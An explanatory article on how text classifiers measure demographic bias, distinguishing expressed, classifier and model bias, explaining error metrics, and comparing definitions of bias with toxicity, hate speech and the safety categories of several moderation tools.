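# Measuring demographic bias in text classifiers: what a bias score measures and how it differs from toxicity

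## Text classifiers, their scores and the three things called bias

A text classifier is a program, such as an email spam filter, that takes a text and returns a label or a score for each of a fixed set of categories. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes classification in general as assigning a category to an input, and gives sorting mail and grading homework as examples.

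Websites, researchers and AI companies also use classifiers to find abusive or prejudiced text. Depending on the product, the score may be called "toxicity" (rude or hostile language), "bias" (prejudice against a demographic group, such as women or Muslims) or "safety" (anything on a list of unwanted content). Readers easily confuse these scores. The word "bias" is also confusing because people use it to describe the classifiers themselves and the language models whose output the classifiers check.

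### How a classifier comes to flag a text

Most text classifiers are trained on examples that people have labelled. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes one such project at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. The team trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or non-toxic, where toxic meant a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "likely to make you leave a discussion". In this kind of training, the network scores each text, and an automatic procedure compares the score with the human label and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring its next score closer to the label. After enough rounds, the network can score comments that no rater has seen. The team tested theirs on 31,866 labelled comments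 kept out of training, 9.6% of them toxic.

The network outputs a score between 0 and 1. To use the score, someone has to choose a threshold, and the system flags any text that scores at or above it. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from an online course, gives the example of two emails with spam scores of 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. Google advises against 0.5, though it looks like the natural choice, when one kind of mistake is worse than the other or when the kind of text being sought is rare.

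A score of 0.8 usually can't be safely read as an 80% chance that the text is toxic, or as twice the toxicity of a text scored 0.4. For example, Jigsaw's Perspective API is a free online service that has returned toxicity scores since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw normalised those scores against a collection that was half toxic, unlike real comment sections. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) similarly notes that a value twice as high on a measure of bias need not mean twice the bias.

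A network learns whatever distinguishes the texts that raters marked from those they didn't, which may not match the product's name or published definition. Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. A rude comment that is unlikely to drive people away therefore doesn't meet the definition but could still be labelled toxic in the training data.

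Accidental patterns in the data matter as much. In the Wikipedia comments, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. If about a tenth of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, roughly half of the comments containing the word were toxic. A network could therefore reduce its training error by using the word as a sign of toxicity, and Dixon and colleagues concluded that theirs had come to associate the word itself with toxicity.

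Some newer tools take a written definition of what to detect. With an LLM judge, a developer writes instructions for a large language model to score or label the text. Guardrail models such as Llama Guard, which check a chatbot's inputs and outputs, accept a written policy along with the text. Hartmann and colleagues observe that whoever writes the policy therefore chooses the definition.

Social scientists distinguish a construct, the defined property that somebody wants to measure, from its operationalisation, the procedure that produces the number. Van der Wal and colleagues give the example of intelligence, which nobody can observe directly, and the IQ test, an imperfect measure of it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the distinction to measuring text that demeans social groups. The researcher first chooses the groups and a definition, then lists observable signs,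 such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and only then builds an instrument to count them, such as a set of guidelines for human annotators. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many harms blamed on unfair computer systems come from a mismatch between the construct and its operationalisation. One of their examples is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but not everyone who offends is arrested. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) extends the argument to the toxicity of language, another construct that can't be observed directly. Validity testing checks for such mismatches.

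### Expressed bias, classifier bias and model bias

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviews 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and finds that they use the word for very different things. Among the papers on "racial bias", some studied prejudice in written text and others studied systems that treated Black authors worse. Even careful later work still uses one term for both. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines "social bias" to include both a stereotype in a sentence and a program that handles one dialect worse than another, though it lists the two as separate harms. Three narrower terms avoid this ambiguity.

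A text has *expressed bias* if it conveys prejudice, stereotypes or unfair treatment of a demographic group. This bias is a property of the text itself, so a sentence that links Muslims with terrorism has it regardless of who or what wrote the sentence and whether any program detects it.

*Classifier bias* means systematic differences between groups in a classifier's scores or errors. Dixon and colleagues call it "unintended bias" because every classifier also has an intended bias. A toxicity classifier should give toxic comments higher scores, but it should not raise a comment's score because the comment mentions gay people.

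*Model bias* means systematic differences in how a text-generating language model writes about or treats groups. It can be invisible in any single output. Gallegos and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about starting out as a data engineer by advising a man on finding useful data sources and a woman on acquiring technical skills. Either answer would pass as ordinary career advice, so a reader can see the bias only by comparing the two.

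The sentence "I am a gay man" shows how expressed bias, classifier bias and model bias differ. It contains no expressed bias, since the speaker states a fact about himself and disparages nobody. Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier nevertheless gave it what Dixon and colleagues called an unreasonably high toxicity score. A classifier that flags this sentence and passes "I am a straight man" is itself biased, and its flag is not evidence of prejudice in the sentence. If a chatbot regularly replies to the same sentence by saying it is sorry to hear it, but gives a friendly greeting to users who say they are straight, that is model bias, even though the user's sentence expresses no bias.

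In practice, one of the three can be mistaken for another. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers had a language model continue a set of prompts and scored the continuations with Perspective. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the continuations but in 4.1% of those scoring above 0.5. This might be model bias, with the model writing abusively about gay people, or classifier bias, with Perspective scoring text higher because it contains the word. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% wrongly flagged and 34% unclear. One person's reading of 50 texts settles little, but it is enough to show that the 4.1% can't be taken at face value as a fact about the model.

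### Counting a classifier's errors

An evaluator measures how often a classifier is wrong by comparing its flags with the judgements of human readers. In an invented example, readers find expressed bias in 20 of 100 texts, and a bias scorer flags 24 of the 100.

| | Text expresses bias | Text does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

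The **base rate** is the share of texts that have the property, here 20 in 100, or 20%. The other measures, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* sets out as formulas, come from the cells:

- The **false positive rate** is the share of texts without the property that the scorer flags: 8 of 80, or 10%.
- The **false negative rate** is the share of texts with the property that it misses: 4 of 20, or 20%.
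- **Precision** is the share of flags that are right: 16 of 24, or 67%.
- **Recall** is the share of true cases that it flags: 16 of 20, or 80%. Recall and the false negative rate always add up to 100%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.73. It is high only when both are high.

Some test sets can measure a classifier's false positive rate but not its false negative rate. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, contains only examples judged harmless, so every flag on it is a false positive and there is no toxic text to miss. At a threshold of 0.5, a classifier used to filter training data for language models flagged 7.81% of the examples as toxic, and HateBERT, another classifier, flagged 31.16%.

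Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose the invented scorer, with its error rates unchanged, is used on a website where 20 texts in 1,000 express bias. It still catches 16 of the 20, but it also flags 10% of the other 980, which is 98 texts. Precision falls from 67% to 14%, so about six flags in seven are now wrong. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, would not reveal this problem, since a program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate on this website.

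All these figures except the base rate also depend on the threshold. Raising it generally removes both false positives and true positives, so precision tends to improve while recall falls. **AUC** does not depend on the threshold, as Google's *ROC and AUC* explains. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. The table's 20 biased and 80 unbiased texts make 1,600 possible pairs. If the biased text has the higher score in 1,440 of them, with no ties, the AUC is 0.9; random scoring would give about 0.5. The AUC can't be calculated from the table alone, because the table records only which side of the threshold each text fell on. A system that has to delete or keep comments still needs a threshold, even if its AUC is good.

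An evaluator can see classifier bias by splitting the table by group. Suppose 20 of the 80 unbiased texts mention gay people, and 6 of the 8 false positives are among those 20. The false positive rate is then 30% for texts that mention gay people and about 3% for the rest, compared with 10% overall.

### Who uses the scores

Perspective was first used to moderate comments. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 tested Perspective, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter language model training data, 61 used it to evaluate language model output, and 18 critiqued it. Jigsaw will close the service after December 31, 2026, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers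 no direct help with moving to another tool. Alternatives include OpenAI's moderation service, which has thirteen fixed categories, and guardrail models such as Llama Guard.

Errors are hardest to see afterwards when a classifier is used to filter training data, because the model is never trained on the text that the filter removed. In the Perspective experiment on language models, the researchers also trained a model on data from which they had removed text with high toxicity scores. Of that model's flagged outputs, 30.2% contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the ordinary model. A likely reason is that filtering had removed much of the plainly abusive output, so mentions of identity made up more of what Perspective still flagged.

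Companies also check chatbots before and after release, as do outside auditors. The Alan Turing Institute's *Toxicity and Bias Detection*, a guide to the technique, lists several such checks, which need different measurements. Screening a mental health chatbot for stigmatising replies means looking for expressed bias in each reply. Checking whether a banking chatbot explains fees equally well to customers from different groups tests for model bias and requires matched conversations. Checking that a moderation assistant does not over-flag minority dialects tests for classifier bias and requires harmless texts in those dialects.

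The harm a biased classifier does depends on how its scores are used. Dixon and colleagues imagine a toxicity classifier that scores every comment containing "gay" above the threshold. If a website deletes whatever the classifier flags, people can hardly discuss the subject there. If moderators review all comments before publication and start with the highest scores, comments with the word may appear sooner, which puts other commenters at a disadvantage. If the site publishes reviewed comments in batches, the bias may have no unfair effect on commenters.

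## What makes a text biased against a group

A broad definition of expressed bias is enough to distinguish it from classifier bias and model bias, but researchers who label thousands of texts need a more exact one. They have to decide, for example, whether a compliment can be a stereotype and whether a true statement can be biased, and different researchers have reached different answers.

The choice of definition affects the results. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, gave 354 US residents definitions of several kinds of media bias and asked each person to rate six news articles on a six-point scale. Gender bias ratings averaged 2.33 under a definition about how visible each gender is and 2.02 under one about stereotyped traits. Language models' ratings varied more with the definition. The largest gap between two definitions of gender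 bias was 0.96 points for GPT-4o and 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding explanation and examples to a definition of gender bias, without changing its target, made no clear difference to people's ratings. Even readers given the same definition of gender bias agreed hardly more than chance would predict.

Blodgett and colleagues (2020) ask anyone who studies bias to state which system behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. They argue that calling something biased is a moral judgement, which readers can't assess without knowing the reasons for it. About a third of the 146 papers they surveyed gave no moral reason. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, examined 90 tests of model bias. In 11% they couldn't tell which bias the test was meant to measure, and in 22% they couldn't tell how a good model would behave.

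### Representational and allocational harm

Much of the literature sorts harms into two kinds. A system does *representational harm* when it portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. It does *allocational harm* when it unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, between groups.

A bias scorer analyzes text, so it can detect mostly representational harm. Allocational harm depends on what someone does afterwards, which researchers rarely study. Thirty of the papers in Blodgett and colleagues' survey gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many justified measuring stereotypes by citing later effects, such as unfair filtering of job applications, but didn't measure those effects. Blodgett and colleagues think this justification is unnecessary because stereotypes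 help people rank groups and excuse the ranking, which does harm even if no particular job application is affected.

Some texts fall between the two kinds because they recommend an allocation. *When in Doubt, Cascade* (2024), by Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues at IBM, gives the example of a speaker who doesn't want to hire a babysitter because the person has facial scars. The speaker insults nobody and makes no general claim about people with scars, but the decision is plainly discriminatory. The paper's definition of bias covers unfair discrimination for or against a person, a group, or a set of ideas or beliefs, so it includes prejudice against a political opinion, which many other definitions leave out.

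### Stereotypes, insults and implications

Social psychologists distinguish stereotypes (beliefs about a group) from prejudice (an unjustified feeling towards it) and discrimination (unfair behaviour). *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. A text can convey any one of the three without the others. "Women are bad drivers" states a stereotype, "I can't stand women drivers" expresses prejudice, and "Don't rent cars to women" recommends discrimination.

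Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) define three verbal forms of bias more precisely in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. They treat an output as a speech act, which is an action performed by saying something. For example, saying "Can you pass the salt?" is a way of making a request.

- A **stereotyping** act presents the members of a group as similar to each other and different from other people, and treats the trait as a sign of truly belonging. "Gay men are not very masculine" implies that a masculine gay man is somehow less authentic.
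- A **demeaning** act also sets a group apart, and it lowers the group's standing, but it doesn't make the trait a test of membership. Their example is "Obviously bisexuals are messed up."
- An **erasing** act passes over differences that matter socially, as in "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing."

None of these sentences contains a slur or a swear word. Prejudice can be even less explicit. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) introduces a scheme for recording what a text implies. Its leading example is the remark that "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". Most listeners will take this to mean that women candidates are less qualified, although the remark doesn't state it.

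A Social Bias Frame is a form with seven entries. Annotators record whether a post could offend anyone, whether its author probably meant to offend, and whether it is lewd. They also record whether it targets a group or only an individual, name the group, and write out the implied statement in simple words. Finally, they record whether the author seems to belong to the group, since members sometimes reclaim a slur or joke about themselves. For a post complaining that Korean artists' names are hard to pronounce, the frame lists possible offence without intent, Korean people as the target, and the implication that they have weird names.

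Sap and colleagues collected three such annotations for each of 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, using workers in the United States and Canada. The workers named exactly the same group about 80% of the time. Models trained on the data reached an F1 of about 80% at classifying whether a post conveyed bias, but they were poor at describing what the post implied.

The form might miss polite prejudice because annotators answered the question about groups only if they had already marked a post as potentially offensive. If an annotator saw nothing offensive in the remark about hiring standards, the frame would not record that the remark targeted women or what it implied about them. The scheme also adopts an American view of which groups hold power, as its creators acknowledge.

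### Bias as a statistical association

*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) defines social bias as the divergence between the associations that link a concept to various groups in a body of text and a reference set of associations that represents no bias. The definition does not mention insults or beliefs.

To measure gender bias about scientists, a researcher would take every three-sentence passage that mentions scientists and count those containing words for one gender but not the other. Suppose 80 passages contain only male words and 20 only female words. Dividing by the total gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2. If the reference is equality, the researcher compares these with 0.5 and 0.5 and adds up the differences:

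|0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5| = 0.6

The score depends on the reference. If 70% of working scientists are men and the researcher takes the workforce as the reference, the same text scores |0.8 − 0.7| + |0.2 − 0.3| = 0.2. If the reference is an older collection of text with the same 80 to 20 split, the score is zero. Bommasani and Liang regard this as a strength because their method requires the researcher to state which comparison is meant. A translation program that exactly reproduces the patterns of its training data is unbiased relative to those data but may still be biased relative to a social ideal. Researchers must still judge which reference is fair, and the score applies only to a collection of passages as a whole.

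### The nine-axis definition

A company that wants to search its training data for biased text has to judge each text individually. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore classifies harmful texts by the demographic characteristics, or axes, they target, regardless of whether the harm is a stereotype, a gendered view of jobs, or hate. Anti-discrimination laws widely protect seven of the nine axes: gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, age, race or ethnicity, nationality and religion. The other two, socioeconomic status and physical appearance, are legally protected only in some places, such as France and Berlin. A text may target several axes at once. A text that targets none counts as unbiased, so the definition excludes attacks on a political party or a profession, even unfair ones.

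Majumdar and colleagues took 46,781 texts from twelve existing datasets, whose labels didn't always agree. One dataset filed bias against Arabs under race and another filed it under religion. Combining them meant settling such conflicts by rule:

- Bias against Arabs or Middle Eastern people counts as racial. Religion is reserved for texts that target a faith or its followers, such as Muslims.
- Bias against Jewish people counts as both racial and religious, because Jewish identity is both.
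- Bias against transgender people goes under gender, not sexual orientation.
- Bias against pregnant people also goes under gender, although a coder might have chosen physical appearance.
- "Chinese" and "Mexican" count as nationalities, while "Asian" and "Hispanic" count as races or ethnicities.

Each rule is defensible, and each affects the totals. Antisemitic texts count toward both race and religion, and they make up many of the texts labeled with both. A reader who sees many texts labeled with two axes might assume that the writers often attacked groups such as Black Muslims, when many of the texts are about one group that has two labels.

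### Six hard cases

"All Muslims are terrorists" is biased under all of these definitions. The table applies three of them strictly to six harder texts. The survey by Gallegos and colleagues defines social bias as unequal treatment arising from historical and structural differences in power, and it defines stereotyping, erasure and other harms separately.

| Text | Gallegos and colleagues | Corvi and colleagues | Majumdar and colleagues |
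|---|---|---|---|
| "Asian people are good at maths" | Not biased | Biased | Biased |
| "On average, women in this survey earned less than men" (true) | Not biased | Not biased | Not biased |
| "The nurse said she was tired" | Not biased | Not biased | Biased |
| "White people are selfish" | Not biased | Only if it strengthens a harmful hierarchy | Biased |
| A history of a science that leaves out the women in it | Biased | Probably biased | Not biased |
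| Two pieces of career advice, harmless alone but unequal for men and women | Biased as a pair | Neither is biased | Neither is biased |

Researchers differ on whether a stereotype must be negative. Gallegos and colleagues define stereotypes as negative, as does *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which tests language models in Spanish and Catalan. Corvi and colleagues include positive and neutral stereotypes, citing the image of Asian Americans as a "model minority" and benevolent sexism, which praises women while assigning them a role. The policy that Majumdar and colleagues give their language models also covers "simplistic positive or negative traits". The broader definition is better because positive stereotypes, like negative ones, presume the same thing about every member of a group. Saying that Asian people are good at maths does this just as saying they are bad drivers does, and it may harm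 an Asian student who struggles with maths. A narrow definition also encourages researchers to look for negative wording. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that such methods miss stereotypes of women as caring, as well as neutral ones about food or dress.

Several definitions of bias explicitly exempt facts about groups. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether language models can find passages that distort a reader's judgement, excludes claims with proper hedges such as "on average". *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) uses a language model to decide whether a sentence reflects beliefs about a group or factual information. *McBE* (2025), a Chinese bias test, separates bias from cultural difference. For example, it is not prejudiced to expect that a man going to a mosque is more likely to be Muslim than Christian.

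A text can contain an accurate number and still be biased. One of the stereotypes in *BAIT* is that migrants' children underperform at school because their parents don't value education. Even if the children do underperform, the text is biased because it attributes the gap to what migrants are like and ignores their circumstances. Definitions that require a stereotype to be false, such as the one in *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?*, are also hard to use in practice, because a scorer that applied them faithfully would have to check facts about every group mentioned in the texts.

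Majumdar and colleagues' policy treats stereotyped gender roles and jobs as bias. It gives "The woman is cooking" as an example of biased text and "The woman is physically strong" as a safe one. By the same rule, a text that calls a nurse "she" is biased and one that calls a nurse "he" is safe, even in a truthful report about a particular nurse. Calling a nurse "she" or "he" makes no claim about women or men in general, so the other two definitions don't cover it. A person might reasonably object to a thousand stories in which every nurse is a woman, but the objection would be to the whole set rather than to any single story.

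**Prejudice against a majority.** Whether "White people are selfish" is biased depends on why bias is wrong. One answer is that bias judges people unfairly by their group, in which case it doesn't matter which group. Majumdar and colleagues' axes fit this answer, since race covers every race and their policy lists both rich and poor people as possible targets. Another answer is that bias helps to keep some groups below others. Gallegos and colleagues build this into their definition, and Corvi and colleagues count a representational harm only if a text strengthens a harmful hierarchy. Under this second answer, some remarks about powerful groups can still be biased. *McBE* gives "men must never show emotions" as an example of bias, because it prescribes a social role that supports the wider system.

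A text can also be biased against a group by leaving it out. Gallegos and colleagues count the phrase "both genders" as harmful because it excludes non-binary people, and they list erasure, the omission of a group's experiences, as a separate harm. Corvi and colleagues also list erasure, but note that it is hard to identify because it often consists of an absence. In a history of science that omits women, every sentence may be accurate and none may target a woman, so a search for targeted groups finds nothing. Only a reader who knows which women did the work can see that they are missing. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that existing tests of language models were generally unable to detect under-representation.

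**The unequal pair.** The career advice comes from the example of the male and female data engineers. Gallegos and colleagues express the requirement of equal treatment as a formula:

|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε

Here M is a measured outcome, G and G′ are two groups, and ε is the largest difference an evaluator will tolerate. M might be the share of answers that assume the user already has technical skills. Two answers would be too few to estimate that share, and a single answer can't violate the formula.

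Bommasani and Liang's measure has no column in the table because it needs a collection of text. With a large enough collection, it could detect any of the six patterns, depending on the reference. Social Bias Frames also have no column, because the outcome depends on whether an annotator first finds the text potentially offensive.

### One text or a comparison

The examples of the nurse and the data engineers raise a more basic disagreement about whether a single text can be biased at all.

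1. To call something biased is to say that it departs from a reference.
2. Where social groups are concerned, the reference is a pattern across many texts, such as how often each group appears in a role.
3. So bias belongs to collections of texts, and no single text has it.

Bommasani and Liang defend the first premise directly, and their view that social bias is systematic supports the second. One objection to the first premise is that some statements about a group are wrong regardless of what is said about other groups. If a model's output is equally abusive about every religion, comparing religions will not reveal a problem, and as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues observe, a company may not want to release a model that is equally negative about everyone. A defender can answer that the reference may be an ideal, such as that nobody should call a whole religion terrorist. That answer keeps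 the first premise but gives up the second, because a single sentence can depart from such an ideal.

The second premise is also weak because a stereotype often contains its own comparison. For example, "Gay men are not very masculine" contrasts gay men with straight men, and a reader can see the contrast without a second text.

Corvi and colleagues' account supports the opposite conclusion.

1. A text that stereotypes or demeans a group helps to entrench a harmful hierarchy as soon as a system produces it.
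2. A reader can tell from the text whether it stereotypes or demeans.
3. So a single text can be biased.

The first premise is open to doubt as a causal claim. Hierarchies persist because people repeat the same ideas over many years, and nobody has measured how much one more sentence contributes. Corvi and colleagues include entrenchment in their definition of representational harm, but they don't show it by experiment. The argument doesn't need this premise, though. It is enough that the sentence makes an unfair claim about people because of their group, which it does even if nobody reads it.

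The objection to the second premise is that a text's words often don't reveal what it does. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "They should all be killed", which sounds like a threat against people until the preceding sentence shows that "they" are computer experiments with a bug. A reader may also need to know who is speaking, or which group a coded phrase refers to. These are good reasons to judge a text in its context, but not to judge it only against a set of other texts.

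The comparison argument doesn't show that single texts are never biased, and the single-text argument, even if it succeeds, doesn't show that all bias is found in single texts. Rauh and colleagues recognize both *instance harms*, where one output is harmful by itself, as with a slur, and *distributional harms*, where outputs are harmful only in aggregate. "He was a doctor" is harmless, but a model that makes doctors male more often than any other gender might do harm. Expressed bias occurs in single texts, while model bias often shows only in aggregate.

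Comparisons also need more care than the formula suggests, because someone has to choose what to compare. Changing "will" to "won't" in "Black people will steal anything" reverses a stereotype about one group, while changing a character from poor to rich switches the group. Rauh and colleagues argue that the choice should reflect the real differences in power between groups.

Confusing the two kinds of harm can put the wrong labels into a scorer's training data. Rauh and colleagues classified 13 of 17 tests for language models as measuring distributional harm. Majumdar and colleagues drew individual texts from twelve datasets, including four of those 13 tests (BBQ, StereoSet, WinoBias and Winogender), to label as biased or unbiased. Some of those texts express a stereotype outright. Others, like the sentence about the nurse, were informative only when compared with a counterpart that used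 a different pronoun. A scorer that learns from them one at a time may learn to treat an ordinary statement about a woman's job as prejudice.

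## How bias differs from toxicity, hate speech and safety categories

Many widely used text classifiers score toxicity or hate speech, or report whether a text falls into one of a provider's safety categories. They are not presented as measures of expressed bias. Toxicity concerns a text's tone and its effect on readers, hate speech concerns whom the text attacks and why, and a safety category covers whatever the provider has decided to forbid.

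A sentence can be toxic, hateful, forbidden and biased at once, which helps explain why people use the words interchangeably. In their study of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues write that the field's datasets and literature commonly confuse toxicity with hate speech. In some of the papers they reviewed, researchers used Perspective's toxicity score to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models without mentioning the mismatch.

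### Toxicity

Jigsaw's definition of a toxic comment, as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make people leave a discussion", joins a judgement about manner to a prediction about readers. Neither part mentions a demographic group. "You're an idiot" can meet it as easily as a racial insult can. (Perspective's raters, as described earlier, followed a looser rule.)

The prediction that toxic comments drive readers away is doubtful as a general claim. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds made people spend less time on them. They also cite evidence that toxic conversations on Twitter grow larger and deeper than others. The same comment seems to repel some readers and hold others. An insult to a political party, for instance, may drive away its supporters and entertain its opponents. If toxicity depends on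 who leaves, a comment can be toxic in one forum and not in another, and a classifier can't distinguish the two cases when its only input is the comment.

Perspective also returned separate scores for threats, insults, profanity, severe toxicity and "identity attack". Some researchers have used the identity attack score as a stand-in for hate speech, usually acknowledging that the two differ. Jigsaw defined each attribute in one sentence but didn't explain how the attributes relate to overall toxicity or whether the list was complete. A study that reports only the toxicity score therefore doesn't show whether a comment scored high because it contained swearing or because it attacked a group.

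### Hate speech

Hate speech attacks or demeans people because of a protected characteristic, such as race or religion, so it requires both hostility and a target group. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tried to train its moderation classifier to require both. Earlier versions had labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The team generated sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filling the gap with either a group, such as Latinos, or an object, such as a black blanket, and labelled only the sentences about groups as hateful. Adding 69,000 of these examples to the training data raised the classifier's score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure that summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds. The team believes the contrast taught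 the classifier not to treat a negative word or the name of a group as hateful by itself.

OpenAI's 2022 labelling scheme also covered milder hostility. It ranked calls for violence against a group as the most severe hateful content, with "derogatory stereotypes" a step below. It excluded neutral statements about a group and hateful statements that a writer quotes to comment on them. A compliment based on a stereotype, such as that Asian people are good at maths, isn't derogatory, so it falls outside this scheme, although Corvi et al. and Majumdar et al. count it as biased.

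*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) defines hate speech more broadly, as "a discursive act of discrimination", meaning speech that works to deny its targets equal opportunities and rights. Such speech can have any tone. One of the paper's examples, from the ToxiGen dataset, is the claim that a person's worth correlates directly with the amount of melanin in their skin. The sentence contains no slur, names no group and sounds like a textbook. Hate speech defined this broadly comes close to expressed bias, since turning someone down for a job because of a group trait also denies equal opportunity. Much biased text isn't hateful under OpenAI's narrower scheme.

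### Safety categories

A safety category is a kind of content that a provider's policy forbids. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the documentation for a guardrail model, lists fourteen, including hate, violent crime, erotica, intellectual property violations, specialized medical advice and false information about when to vote. Meta took thirteen from a taxonomy by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and added one for abuse of the tools a chatbot uses to run code.

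Much of this content is neither rude nor prejudiced, and whether it is unwanted depends on the product. A hospital's chatbot for its doctors may have to give the specialized medical advice that Llama Guard's default policy forbids. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper on a family of guardrail models from Alibaba, describes a way for operators to add or redefine a category through written instructions, without retraining the model. The same text can therefore be safe under one policy and unsafe under another.

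### A grid of bias and toxicity

Expressed bias and toxicity can each occur without the other:

| | Toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| **Expresses bias** | "Muslims are vermin" | A polite refusal to hire a babysitter because of facial scars |
| **Expresses no bias** | "I hate you! You are so stupid." | "I am a gay man" |

"Muslims are vermin" dehumanizes a religious group and is plainly abusive, so it would also count as hate speech. The babysitter example comes from Nagireddy and colleagues.

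*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) gives a subtler example of polite bias, using two invented groups. A user asks which qualities matter for leadership. The chatbot replies that people have historically viewed Karethians as resilient and able to bear the pressure, while they often view Dravaren as nurturing and better suited to supportive roles. A moderator looking for hostility would find none, because the answer compliments both groups, but it still steers Dravaren away from leadership.

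The insult in the lower left cell comes from Microsoft's documentation. It attacks one person and refers to no group. A listener who knew that the speaker talked this way only to women might suspect prejudice, but the evidence would come from the speaker's other conversations rather than the insult itself.

Safety needs its own dimension because text can be unsafe without being rude or mentioning any group. Polite directions for shoplifting belong in the lower right cell of the grid, beside "I am a gay man", yet OpenAI gives "how to shoplift" as an example of what its moderation service should flag as illicit. An "unsafe" label is therefore not evidence of bias or toxicity unless the category is also given.

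Human annotators can apply these distinctions with fair consistency. To train Granite Guardian, IBM's guardrail model, Padhi and colleagues had three people independently label each of 7,000 pairs of prompts and responses. The guidelines illustrated bias with a refusal to hire "an 'orange' person", profanity with an angry sentence containing a censored swear word, and unethical behaviour with a question about stealing from a bank. Agreement on the prompts was 0.87 for bias, 0.82 for profanity and 0.89 for unethical behaviour. Such scores can overstate consistency when most texts fall outside a category, because annotators then agree mainly that the category doesn't apply.

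### Where five providers put bias

OpenAI, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and Alibaba all publish definitions of what their tools detect. Only IBM's list has a category named for bias, and none of the five has one named toxicity. Jigsaw has told users of Perspective that other tools take inspiration from it, but researchers who switch to one of these five must choose among categories such as harassment, hate and profanity.

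**Bias as a form of hate.** OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines hate as content that voices or encourages hatred of people for their religion, caste, nationality, race or ethnicity, gender, disability or sexual orientation. Harassment covers harassing language towards any target, including hateful content about unprotected groups such as chess players. Neither definition mentions stereotypes, although the 2022 scheme did. The model dates from September 2024, and OpenAI's online guide still gave the same definitions in November 2026.

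Meta has published two versions of its hate category. The documentation for Llama Guard 4 covers responses that "demean or dehumanize people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". The sample policy in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, which developers can paste into their instructions to the model, also forbids content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes". This addition matters for text like the answer about leadership, which doesn't demean anyone outright. Two companies that say they use Llama Guard's hate category may therefore have given the model different instructions.

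**Bias as a separate risk.** IBM defines social bias as "prejudice based on identity or characteristics" and profanity as "use of offensive language or insults". It groups both under harm, but a developer can check for either one alone. Version 4.1 of IBM's guardian models separates the categories further, according to an unofficial copy of the model's documentation, *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* (April 2026). Under the new definitions, profanity typically excludes slurs against groups, unethical behaviour excludes explicit bias, and social bias includes unfairly favouring a group.

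Microsoft's "hate and fairness" category puts bias and insults on one scale. It covers attacks on people or identity groups and discriminatory language about them. Its examples include personal appearance, body size, harassment and bullying.

Microsoft's guide to Azure AI Content Safety describes a scale from 0 to 7 for such content. Level 2 includes statements like "I hate you", but also praise or protection of identity groups. Level 3 covers stereotypes and prejudiced views, such as a complaint that the members of some group "are all so aggressive". Developers can choose a simpler scale with four values, which reports both levels as 2. A score of 2 may then mean a stereotype, personal hostility or a defence of a minority, and developers can't tell which from the score alone.

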